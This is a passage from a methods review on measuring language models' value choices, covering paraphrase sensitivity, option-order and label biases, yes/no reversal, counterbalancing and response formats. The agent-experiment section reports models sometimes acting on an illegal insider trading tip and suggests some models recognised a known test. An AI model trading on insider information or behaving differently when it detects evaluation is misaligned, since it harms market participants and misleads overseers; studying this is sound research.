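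Changing the point of view can change what a reader infers. If the brother in the siblings scenario asks the model for advice, the model may give his interests the most weight. If the doctor asks, it may put professional duty first. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote each of their Reddit posts, which were already in the first person, as a new first-person version and a third-person version. Both versions left out the forum's usual vocabulary. Verdicts changed in 21.3% of cases for the first-person versions and 27.3% for the third-person versions, or 24.3% overall. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the small edits but changed in these rewritten versions.

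That contrast overstates the effect of point of view, because the small edits changed only one sentence or detail, while the new versions rewrote the whole story. The first-person versions kept the original point of view, yet the share of verdicts they changed was only 6 percentage points lower than for the third-person versions. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the rewriting, including the loss of the forum's vocabulary, and not from the change in point of view.

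A study of domains should keep polarity and point of view the same in every paraphrase and every domain. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of either can add it as a separate factor and use both levels in every domain.

### A full set of wordings in every domain

Wording has to be crossed with domain, so that each paraphrase appears in every domain. Five paraphrases of the medical scenarios and one of the business scenarios would show how stable the medical score is, but not whether the gap between domains is stable. Researchers can cross the two by paraphrasing the skeleton and then filling in the details for each domain. The third medical wording and the third business wording then have the same sentence structure, and researchers can compute the gap separately for each wording.

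The table gives invented percentages of candid choices. The two models have the same medical scores and the same average financial score, so the average gap between medical and financial scores is 10 points for both.

| Wording | Medicine, both models | Finance, model A | Gap, model A | Finance, model B | Gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 60 | +12 | 27 | +45 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | +10 | 75 | −20 |
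| 3 | 80 | 66 | +14 | 50 | +30 |
| 4 | 64 | 55 | +9 | 79 | −15 |
| 5 | 49 | 44 | +5 | 39 | +10 |
| Average | 64 | 54 | +10 | 54 | +10 |

Model A's medical score ranges from 49% to 80% depending on the wording. But its scores in the two domains rise and fall together, and its candour score is higher in medicine under every wording. If the five wordings are treated as a sample of those a researcher might have written, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between domains is about 10 ± 4 points. For model B the interval is about 10 ± 35 points, and two of the five wordings, used alone, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

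Crossing also keeps differences between wordings from being mistaken for differences between domains. A researcher who used wording 1 for medicine and wording 2 for finance would report a gap of 27 points for model A, while one who used wording 5 for medicine and wording 3 for finance would report −17. Averaging over the full set of wordings in both domains removes the wording difference, and the spread of the gaps shows how far to trust the average. A later section uses variance components to do the same for several surface factors at once.

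### How far paraphrase alone can move a decision

The largest shifts come from an experiment on agents, language models that can act by calling software tools. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three simulated deployments, each of which ended in a single decision under time pressure:

- **Chemical spill.** An agent that monitors a factory detects a leak. Its instructions say to leave intervention until after a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape.
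- **Smart-home upsell.** A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who previously turned one down on grounds of cost.
- **Fintech transparency.** A customer asks what a financial company does with personal data. The agent knows the answer but has instructions to link to the online policy instead.

The researchers wrote five full paraphrases of each scenario and crossed them with five escalation levels, which raised one morally relevant quantity in steps: the harm from the spill, the price of the upgrade, or the sensitivity of the data. Both options were defensible in these ambiguous versions. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model and measured the verdict rate, the share of runs in which the model took a specified action, such as entering the intervention code. They also ran another 50 combinations per scenario, 20 times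 each, with added facts that settled the dilemma one way or the other. In total, each model made 10,500 decisions.

For each model, the researchers report the largest difference between any two paraphrases at the same escalation level. It ranged from 46 points for Mistral Large to 97 for GPT-5.4 and 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and exceeded 50 points for eight of the nine models. These are worst cases across five levels in each of three scenarios, but chance cannot account for them. With 100 runs per combination and a true rate of 50%, sampling noise alone would typically produce a largest difference of about 20 points.

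Libert and colleagues also calculate a stability score, which uses all five paraphrases and all five levels. At each level, let p₁ to p_K be the verdict rates under K paraphrases, p̄ their average, and n the number of runs behind each rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Variance of the observed rates: s² = Σ(pₖ − p̄)² / (K − 1)
2. Variance expected from sampling noise: p̄(1 − p̄) / n
3. Between-paraphrase variance: s² minus the noise, or zero if the result is negative
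4. Stability: S = 1 − √(average between-paraphrase variance over the levels / v_max)

Here v_max is the largest value s² can take, reached when the paraphrases split as evenly as possible between rates of 0 and 1. For five paraphrases it is 0.30. A score of 1 means paraphrasing makes no difference beyond noise, and 0 means it makes the greatest difference possible.

Suppose the five rates at one level are 0.90, 0.80, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.40. Their average is 0.65 and the squared deviations sum to 0.31, so s² is 0.31 / 4 = 0.0775. Sampling noise accounts for 0.65 × 0.35 / 100, or about 0.002, which leaves a between-paraphrase variance of about 0.075. Dividing by 0.30 gives 0.25, whose square root is 0.50, so the stability is 0.50. The rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

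Subtracting the noise matters because its size depends on the number of runs. With only ten runs per paraphrase, noise would add about 0.023 to the variance in this example, and without the subtraction a perfectly stable model would look unstable. Averaging over levels can also hide instability in one of them. If the other four levels were completely stable, the overall score would be 0.78 despite the 60-point spread in the remaining level. A stability score also doesn't show whether a domain gap is trustworthy. Model A in the table above varies a great deal between wordings but keeps the same ordering of domains.

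Wording and content both had large effects in these experiments. Averaged over the paraphrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Verdict rates generally stayed flat or moved in one direction as the stakes rose, and the monotonicity score, which measures this, fell below 0.9 in only five of the 27 model-scenario combinations. A model can therefore respond sensibly on average to a morally relevant change, even though its answer to any one version of the question depends heavily on the phrasing.

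Sensitivity to paraphrasing also varied between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the data policy in nearly every ambiguous fintech run at every level, so results could hardly differ between paraphrases there. Its 99-point spread must have come from one of the other two scenarios. Because each deployment had only one scenario, it is impossible to tell whether the variation reflects a difference between finance and other domains or between the three particular stories.

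The paper doesn't describe independent raters checking that the paraphrases were equivalent, so some of the largest shifts may come from a version that strengthened or weakened an instruction. A further experiment reduces this worry somewhat. It used a published scenario in which a trading agent can act on an illegal insider tip, and varied the scenario's surface features separately, with 300 runs per version. Four models sometimes acted on the tip. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 0% of runs with some company names and in up to 88.7% in other versions. Across the four models, changing the stock, the tools or the people's names had weak to moderate effects, with an average association of 0.11 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). The association was 0.20 to 0.25 for company name and formatting, and above 0.53 for rewriting the sentences. Even names need to be the same in every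 domain, or to rotate through all of them. Three other models never acted on the tip in 27,000 runs, perhaps because they had learned to recognise a well-known test.

### Studies that found little sensitivity

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 in each of five domains: career, finance, education, relationships and ethics. For every request, two language models wrote actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options. Ten models answered the questions under five versions of the instructions and also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values.

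The measure of sensitivity was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across versions divided by the average. It was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. It was 1.8% in a related task that asked models to choose the action that fitted a given value, and 1.7% in another that asked them to act as someone who held that value.

These low figures for decisions come from a much narrower change in wording than the questionnaire's. The five versions varied the instruction, for example "choose the most appropriate action" or "select the single best action", and kept every scenario and option word for word. Among the questionnaire versions, one asked about the model's "personality" and another about its reasoning patterns. They also labelled the answer scale differently, so that "somewhat" was the fourth of six points in one version and the third in another. This changed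 the measuring scale as well as the wording, which may help explain the higher figure.

Averaging hides even more, because the 2.5% describes how often models chose each value across the whole set of questions, not how often their answers to individual questions changed. Each value was an option in 6,000 questions. A model that picked at random would choose it about 1,500 times, give or take 34, which is a coefficient of variation of about 2.2%. A model whose answers never changed would score zero. A result of 2.5% is therefore compatible with many changed answers that cancelled out. It does show that rewording an instruction has little effect on a model's overall value profile, which is useful for studies that compare such profiles.

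Huang and colleagues found that the models' profiles fell into two groups, one for relationships and ethics and one for the other three domains. They averaged over the five instructions first, so instruction wording is unlikely to explain the grouping. But the scenarios came from different forums and each had only one wording, so the grouping could reflect the domains or the way people write in those forums.

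The other study with small shifts did rewrite the situation itself. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games in which the ethical choice was usually less profitable. For example, a company decides each month whether to train its AI on private user data. Across the ethical settings, models made the moral choice between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time. To test wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of two of their 32 configurations and ran them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The share of moral choices differed from the original by an average of 1.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

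Three of the four combinations of model and configuration started so close to 0% or 100% that they could hardly move in one direction. With the original wording, both models behaved morally 100% of the time in a game about honest reporting to a business partner, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 1.7% of the time in the game about private data. Only GPT-4o in the second game, at 75%, was far from both limits. If the reported differences are absolute and all the movement came from that combination, its average shift was still only about 7 points. Ceiling and floor effects therefore explain part of the small average, but not why GPT-4o was so stable in the second game. Some of the paraphrases were also not neutral. One described the options as "ethically sourced" and "ethically questionable" data, while another referred only to privacy.

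The two configurations also differed in game, moral setting, opponent and risk of bankruptcy. Backmann and colleagues show that some decisions stay the same after a full rewrite, but their design can't test whether wording matters more in one setting than another.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a small scale. Five model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning, gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both versions in at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs. Even ten matches out of ten would be compatible with verdicts changing in about one in four such pairs overall. Comparing yes-or-no verdicts also misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%, because "yes" is still the more likely answer.

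The table sets these results beside one another.

| Study | What changed | What the result describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libert and colleagues | Whole scenario | Largest gap between paraphrases at one level of one scenario | 46 to 99 points, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | Instruction only | Choice shares pooled over up to 15,000 questions | 2.5% coefficient of variation |
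| Backmann and colleagues | Whole description of the game | Average of 12 comparisons, mostly near 0% or 100% | 1.8 points |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | One sentence or detail | Share of verdicts that changed | 7.5%, against 8.3% on repetition |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Scenario | Share of ten verdicts that changed | 0% to 10% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers reworded. Within the insider-trading scenario, the effect tended to grow with the amount of text changed, and two of the studies with low figures changed very little. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies averaged their results. If paraphrasing shifts each scenario's result independently, with a standard deviation of 27 points as in the worked example, the average over 600 scenarios in a domain would vary by only about 1 point. The same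 sensitivity to wording would therefore look large in an experiment with one scenario and negligible in one with hundreds.

This helps large domain comparisons only if the shifts are unrelated. When one phrase recurs throughout a domain, its effect can push every scenario the same way and will not average out. Chalkidis's politically neutral prompts had this problem, because the same topic phrases appeared in all the templates for climate change. Neither explanation fully accounts for GPT-4o's stability in the game about private data, and models probably also differ in how strongly they favor one option in a given decision. A researcher could separate these causes by paraphrasing the Reddit scenarios in *Knowing But Not Doing* and reporting both the changed answers and the change in each domain's profile.

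### Does wording matter more in some domains?

If models are more sensitive to wording in finance than in medicine, a domain gap measured with one phrasing may reflect that difference in sensitivity. The most direct evidence comes from the negation study, in which Elkins and Chun tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, two in each of seven domains. Each dilemma appeared with four proposals: that someone should act, that they should not, and two longer versions that also mentioned the goal, such as saving a daughter "even if it means" robbing a store. Each model answered every version 30 times.

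The researchers converted the answers to a common scale, on which disagreeing with "should not rob" counts as support for robbery. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest rate of support across the four versions minus the lowest, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. The averages by domain were:

| Domain | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Financial | 0.65 |
| Military | 0.63 |
| Business | 0.63 |
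| Legal | 0.45 |
| Science | 0.38 |
| Education | 0.37 |
| Medical | 0.36 |

Wording could drastically change a comparison between domains. In the robbery dilemma, which counts as financial, support among the 12 commercial models was about 35% for "should" and 79% for "should not", with each model weighted equally. In the medical dilemmas, their support was 41% for "should" and 7% for "should not". A researcher who used only positive proposals would therefore find support only 6 points higher in medicine, while one who used only negative proposals would find it 72 points higher in the financial dilemma. This difference is consistent with an interaction between wording and domain.

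Elkins and Chun call the difference between domains exploratory, and two dilemmas per domain are far too few to establish it. The financial dilemmas are whether to rob a store to pay for surgery and whether to withhold taxes from a repressive government. The medical ones are which patient should get the only dose of a drug and whether to report a patient's plan to assault someone. These four dilemmas differ in legality, the values at stake and how clear the professional rules are. Elkins and Chun suggest that established medical principles may steady the models' answers, but this explanation fits the threatened assault much better than the single dose. Dilemmas on which a model is almost undecided also tend to look more sensitive to wording, whatever their domain.

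The index itself adds uncertainty. The two longer versions change the goal and structure of the sentence as well as its polarity, so the scores by domain do not isolate negation. Disagreeing with a negative proposal is also an unreliable sign of support. Of 102 responses that the common scale counted as support, human annotators found that 39 did not endorse the action, including 25 in which the model's reasoning opposed it. After human coding, the estimated rate of genuine support across all the dilemmas was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller difference than the agree-or-disagree answers suggest for many models.

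A proper test would keep the conflict, the stakes and the sentence structure the same across domains, with many scenarios per domain and several ordinary paraphrases of both the positive and the negative proposal. Researchers could then see whether the financial scenarios remain more sensitive. Until someone runs that test, a domain gap measured with a single phrasing is weak evidence of a domain effect, particularly if the phrasing is negative.

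## Balancing option order, labels and answer words

Even when scenarios and paraphrases match across domains, the answer format can favour one value. A model may lean towards the first option, the letter B or the word "no", whatever these stand for. The simplest control is to ask each question in both option orders. A fuller control also swaps the labels, and a yes-or-no question needs a reversed version. Each control separates another bias from the model's stance, which is its preference between the two courses of action, but doubles the number of questions.

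### Swapping the order

Take the model from the first section that chose honesty over loyalty 78% of the time when the honest option came first and 38% when it came second. Call these rates p₊ and p₋. Huang combines them in two ways:

- Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.78 + 0.38 − 1 = 0.16
- Bias: b = p₊ − p₋ = 0.78 − 0.38 = 0.40

Both scores run from −1 to 1. A positive z means that the model favours honesty, and a positive b means that it favours whichever option comes first. The effect of order cancels in z, and the preference for honesty cancels in b. The stance, z, is the average rate (here 58%) rescaled so that an even split is zero. A gap of 0.20 in z between two domains therefore equals a gap of 10 percentage points in the average rate.

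Researchers need both scores, z and b, for each domain. In the first section's example, where the model has an order effect only in medicine, z is 0.16 in both domains, but b is 0.40 in medicine and zero in business.

The order of the options can change a whole ranking of values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, five models judged which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty and sanctity, which made 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six sets of these pairs, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" instead of sampling answers. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity set, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. For Grok, physical care fell from first place to sixth in one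 set.

An exact match across seven principles is a strict test, since a single pair near 50% can reverse and change the ranking. The 26 out of 30 result therefore doesn't mean that most individual choices flipped. With all severity sets and both orders combined, four of the five models had coherent and very similar rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. More worryingly, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the combined ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The averaging covered both severity and order, so this result doesn't show which was responsible. Studies should publish the ranking from each order next to the balanced one, especially as the *STONIC* results also show position sensitivity in every case eligible for the test.

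### Swapping the labels

If the first option is always labelled A, swapping the options changes both their positions and their labels. To separate the two effects, researchers print the option labelled B first in half of the questions. Each conflict then has four versions, with the honest option first or second and labelled A or B. The order bias is the difference between the averages with the honest option first and with it second, and the label bias is the difference between the averages with it labelled A and with it labelled B.

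Labels can matter even when they carry no meaning. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgments, and that the way earlier studies presented the options had confounded their results. Labels still matter in newer models. When Huang had A and B stand for yes and no in every combination, Claude Opus 5 without reasoning chose B about 66% of the time, but it had almost no preference when the labels were 1 and 2.

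It might seem better to find a neutral pair of labels than to balance them. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, give a good reason not to rely on this. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied five features in a crossed design with 32 versions of each question:

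- the order of the two sets
- the order of their labels
- letters or symbols as labels
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

The items in each set were random, so an unbiased model would have chosen each position and each label half the time. GPT-4 chose the set listed first in 63% of cases, and B over C in 74% of the lettered questions. With the symbols % and * as labels, the label preference fell to 54%, but the preference for the first position rose from 54% to 73%. Removing one cue apparently made the model rely more on another. Asking for an explanation reduced the order and letter biases but didn't eliminate either. In a second experiment with single words, telling the model that the order and labels were random had almost no effect.

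These models are now old, and comparing country lists involves no values, so the percentages don't apply to current value studies. The interactions are more informative. In Llama 3.1, the symbols did not reduce the label bias, and the most biased version of the question was different from GPT-4's. A version that looks neutral in a pilot with one model may therefore be badly biased in another. Crossing order and labels within every domain removes the need to find a neutral version.

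### Reversing a yes-or-no question

Some studies describe one action and ask whether the model approves. A model that answers "yes" is then approving the action, but it is also choosing a particular word and the first option in "yes or no". Huang built a set of crossed questions to separate these. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered them, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The questions covered 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each dilemma was a choice between the action with the better overall consequences and one that followed a moral rule. The main analysis of the 1.35 million trials used 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

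The simpler design is a 2×2 crossing of the verb with the printed order of the answers. For a doctor who could tell a patient the truth, it would give these four questions:

| Does the model … telling the truth? | Printed answers | Honest answer | Place of honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve of | yes or no | yes | first |
| oppose | yes or no | no | second |
| approve of | no or yes | yes | second |
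| oppose | no or yes | no | first |

With "yes or no", changing the verb moves the honest answer from "yes" in first place to "no" in second place. If the model's choices change, either the word or the place could be the reason. Printing "no or yes" reverses the effect of place but leaves the effect of the word as it was. Let d be the bias score b for one printed order, with p₊ as the rate of honest choices for "approve" and p₋ as the rate for "oppose". Then:

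- d with "yes" first = word bias + place bias
- d with "no" first = word bias − place bias

Half the sum of the two scores is the word bias, and half their difference is the place bias.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the score furthest from zero, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. Of this, −0.70 comes from the word and −0.21 from its position, so the model leaned strongly towards "no" and more weakly towards the answer printed last. This split implies a score of −0.49 with "no" first. The model therefore said "no" to more than 95% of the questions when "yes" came first and about 75% when "no" came first, although half the questions asked whether it approved of an action and half whether it opposed the same action. Huang could decode all four answers in only 43% of the planned sets for this configuration, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

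### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

Balancing the printed order doesn't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict. Huang's fuller 2×2×2 design uses letters for the answers, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varies the verb, which letter means yes and which answer comes first. Across the eight versions, each verdict appears with each letter and in each position equally often, and supports each course of action equally often. A model whose answers depend only on the action should affirm half the time. Huang calls any departure from half "verdict attachment".

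GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning would have passed the simpler test. Its score was −0.08 with "yes" first, its word bias was −0.03, and both intervals included zero. But with A and B, its verdict attachment was +0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.58. It gave the affirmative answer about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved and about 85% when asked whether it opposed, an average of about 71%. The attachment appeared with all five label pairs at all three reasoning levels, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden it in the yes-or-no version, or the letters may have changed how the model handled the question, and yes-or-no answers alone can't show which.

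Such a bias can easily produce a false domain effect. Suppose that in every medical item we ask whether the model approves of telling the truth, and in every business item we ask whether it opposes it. A model with Luna's bias but no preference between honesty and loyalty would appear to choose honesty 71% of the time in medicine and 29% in business.

The size of the attachment also depends on how researchers reverse the question. "Approve" and "oppose", like "should" and "should not", are not perfect opposites. Huang repeated the experiment with three configurations, this time rewriting the whole question around the alternative action. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with an interval that included zero, and a word bias of −0.29 appeared where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's word bias grew from −0.70 to −0.85. These scores depend on both the model and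 how the question is asked, so researchers can't measure them once and subtract them from later results.

Letting models reason first reduces some biases. Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at high effort, but its yes-or-no score stayed at about −0.08, so the yes-or-no test alone would not have shown the improvement. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. Every configuration had at least one bias whose interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and excluding biases below 0.05.

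For most studies of value conflicts, the easiest solution is to avoid yes-or-no questions. If the model chooses between "tell the patient" and "wait until tomorrow", neither option means "yes", and four versions of each question are enough to balance order and labels. A study that has to use yes-or-no questions should reverse them in every domain, preferably in more than one way.

### Checking the stance without a forced choice

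Balanced answers could still give the wrong stance if every version shared some bias. Huang checked for this with two other measures. In the graded ruler, the model rates how acceptable each course of action is, in separate conversations, and Huang subtracts one course's average rating from the other's. The ruler has 24 versions, which combine two number scales, two scale directions, three wordings and the two courses. The result is a stance θ between −1 and 1, where zero means the model rates both courses equally acceptable.

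Ratings were also biased, but much less than yes-or-no answers. Across configurations, the typical spread in θ between equivalent rating versions was 0.10 to 0.21, while biases in the yes-or-no answers reached about 0.9. Repeating the same version would not have reduced the spread much, because in the median configuration about 90% of the variation came from differences between versions.

In the other check, models stated in their own words what they would do, and two judge models from different families classified each reply as choosing one course, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. Both judges found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and never assigned the same reply to opposite courses. Huang checked 120 difficult replies and found somewhat less agreement on whether a reply committed to anything, which is the source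 of most of the ambiguity.

The stances from free text correlated with those from the graded ruler at a median of r = 0.87 across 21 configurations, and equally well with the balanced yes-or-no stances. This is good evidence that balancing recovers more than a habit of answering. It is weaker evidence about the size of a gap between domains, because two measures can rank the 18 dilemmas similarly while one spreads them further apart. The dilemmas were also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data.

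### Why the same bias looks smaller in some domains

A surface factor changes more answers when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic model:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how far the surface factor shifts the model along the stance scale. The width s sets the range of stances over which the model's choice is uncertain. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from one choice to the other near θ = 0.

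In this example, a model has m = 0.1 and s = 0.2 in every domain, and the surface factor is option order. The table shows the model's choices at three stances.

| Stance θ | Honest option first (p₊) | Honest option second (p₋) | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 73% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 97% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.05 |

If the medical dilemmas are ties and the business ones have a stance of 0.6, option order will seem to matter five times as much in medicine, even though susceptibility to order is the same in both and only the difficulty of the choices differs. A researcher who piloted the business items and found a bias of 0.05 might wrongly conclude that the medical items need no balancing.

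Using the same option order in both domains removes order bias from the difference only if the bias adds the same number of points in each. Here, the model would appear 35 points more honest in business if the honest option always came first and 55 points more honest if it always came second, compared with 45 points when the order is balanced.

To find out whether susceptibility itself differs between domains, researchers can measure θ with ratings and compare dilemmas that have similar stances. They can also fit m and s separately in each domain, if each has enough dilemmas near a tie. Huang's results show why that condition matters. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no word bias although 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near its tie, which is fairly good evidence of low susceptibility. Gemini 3 Flash had similarly small measured biases, but only three dilemmas were near its tie, and the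 fit suggested sizeable underlying biases in word and place. Huang did not compare domains, so it is still unknown whether models are more susceptible in medicine than in business.

The logistic model is better for understanding the problem than for correcting individual scores. Huang used it to predict the biases of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas before decoding the answers. The predicted averages were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the place, compared with observed averages of −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for single dilemmas correlated with the results at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the place. For place, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than using the model.

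### When balancing hides a bias

A model that always picks the first option will choose honesty every time it is listed first and never when it is listed second, so its average of 50% looks like indifference. Brucks and Toubia found that taking the majority answer over all 32 versions of a question brought the choice between their random sets to the expected 50%, but they point out that a coin flip would do the same. In a separate experiment, they found that combining versions also made the answers more accurate when judged against an independent measure of word similarity, but value conflicts usually offer no such standard.

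Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, examined how often this happens. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as loyalty and fairness or candour and care. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times, 20 times in each arrangement of the options. The researchers used an extremity index to measure how far a model's choices were from an even split. The index is the average of |P − 0.5| × 2, where P is the balanced rate for one value. They also counted a dilemma as locked if the letter the model chose most often was the same in both arrangements.

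In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, so its balanced rate was exactly 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. These three models also had the lowest extremity. Opus's extremity was 0.34 overall but 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it was not locked, so it was not undecided on every dilemma.

Some locks occur by chance. A model with no preference in a dilemma will still give the same most common letter in both arrangements about 34% of the time, or in about six of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek and Opus were clearly above that level, but Sonnet's nine locks could be chance. Two arrangements per dilemma are also too few to show whether a model favours the letter B or the option listed second. Separating the two requires testing each option order with each labelling.

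The researchers then reran the three models under other conditions. In the table, "client" means the software used in the original test, which was a subscription command-line tool for the Claude models. The middle condition uses the provider's API directly, without reasoning.

| Model | Extremity: client | Extremity: direct | Extremity: with reasoning | Locked: client | Locked: direct | Locked: with reasoning |
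|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | – | 0.63 | 100% | – | 22% |

Changing the software accounted for the whole rise in extremity for Opus and Sonnet, with reasoning off both before and after the change. One likely reason is the hidden instructions that such tools add. When Won and colleagues added generic agent instructions to direct requests, Opus's choice rates moved by an average of 17 points and Sonnet's by 13. Opus refused to pick a letter in 85 of 720 direct requests without the instructions, and never refused with them. Researchers should therefore use the same software, instructions and reasoning setting for every domain. If they collect medical answers through one tool and business answers through another, they may mistake a difference caused by the tools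 for a domain effect.

Refusals can also create a false lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 answers to one dilemma, for example by replying that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. The program that read the answers extracted an option letter from those sentences, so the dilemma appeared locked. The lock disappeared when the program accepted only answers that began with an option letter. Refusals may well be more common in medicine than in business, so studies should count them separately in each domain.

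An average near 50% is therefore ambiguous. Didenko and colleagues cite survey research in which models' answers became close to random after researchers adjusted for order and label bias. To interpret such a result, researchers should publish, for each domain, how often a choice flips when the option order changes and how often it flips when they repeat the question in the same order. The invented examples below all average 50% for honesty.

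| Behaviour in a domain | Flips when the order changes | Flips on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% |
| Undecided in every dilemma | 50% | 50% |
| Always honest in half the dilemmas, always loyal in the rest | 0% | 0% |

For a single dilemma, the flip rate when the order changes minus the flip rate on repetition equals b². For example, if the model chooses an option 78% of the time in one order and 38% in the other, about 57% of choices flip when the order changes and 41% flip on repetition. The difference of 16 points is 0.40 squared. Because b² is never negative, opposite biases don't cancel when it is averaged across dilemmas. If the model prefers the first option in some dilemmas and the second in others, the average of b could be zero and hide both biases. As with b, a domain with more tied dilemmas usually has more flips, so flip rates are easiest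 to compare between dilemmas with similar stances.

In *Right vs. Right*, an early large study of value conflicts covering 1,730 dilemmas and 20 models, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) discarded the dilemmas in which a model's choice flipped. They asked each model to choose between two actions and, separately, whether the first action was better than the second. They asked each question with the actions in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in both orders of the first question in 96.1% of dilemmas, but in all four versions in only 82.7%. In the dilemmas with four matching answers, the models they kept for this analysis preferred truth to loyalty 93% of the time.

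This filter shows firm preferences clearly, but it removes close cases, which may be more common in some domains than others. Suppose that out of 100 medical dilemmas, a model firmly favours truth in 60 and loyalty in 20, and is undecided in 20. Out of 100 business dilemmas, it firmly favours truth in 30 and loyalty in 10, and is undecided in 60. If undecided cases split evenly, the model chooses truth in 70% of medical dilemmas and 60% of business dilemmas. If the researcher keeps only the firm cases, the rate is 75% in both, and the domain effect disappears. A balanced comparison should keep every dilemma and report the flip rates alongside the results.

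## Comparing forced choice with ratings and open answers

Balancing the order and labels of two options shows which one a model prefers, but not whether it would have chosen either if it could have answered differently. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same situations in several response formats. When they do, the value ranking from ratings is fairly close to the one from forced choices, while the ranking from open answers is further from both. Part of that difference comes from the models, and part comes from the programs that code open answers, which often disagree about the values in a text. Researchers comparing domains have to separate these two sources, because a coding program could work better on medical answers than on business ones.

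### What each format asks of a model

In the siblings scenario, a forced choice makes the model pick between telling the brother what his sister said and keeping it confidential. The model can't hedge, so every answer counts towards one value. But a model that is undecided, or that would do neither, also has to pick, and its answer looks the same as a firm preference.

Ratings remove the conflict between two courses of action because the model rates each one separately. Researchers can still compare the two ratings, but a tie doesn't show which action the model would choose.

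In an open answer, the model can suggest an option the question's writer left out, such as asking the sister for permission to tell her brother. It can also raise values the writer never meant to test, such as respect for the law. Open answers are closest to how people use chatbots, but the result depends on how the answers are coded.

Adding "both are equal" or "it depends" to a forced choice lets an undecided model avoid picking a side. Some researchers deliberately leave out middle answers. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses "agree" and "disagree" instead of a longer scale, partly because models use the intermediate points inconsistently and may choose the middle without engaging with the question. That concern is reasonable, but removing the middle answer doesn't give an undecided model a preference. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning from survey research that forced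 choice may replace one response effect with another.

### The same situations in three formats

*STONIC* is the most thorough comparison of formats so far. It uses 5,144 situations from four existing banks: 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, 680 short moral choices and 104 longer social situations. Each situation comes with two ready-made responses, or five for the social situations. *STONIC* tests 35 configurations, meaning models with fixed settings. Twenty are tuned to follow instructions and 15 are base models, which have only learned to continue text. The models are fairly small, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.6 27B, and include none of the leading commercial ones.

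Each configuration met every situation in three formats:

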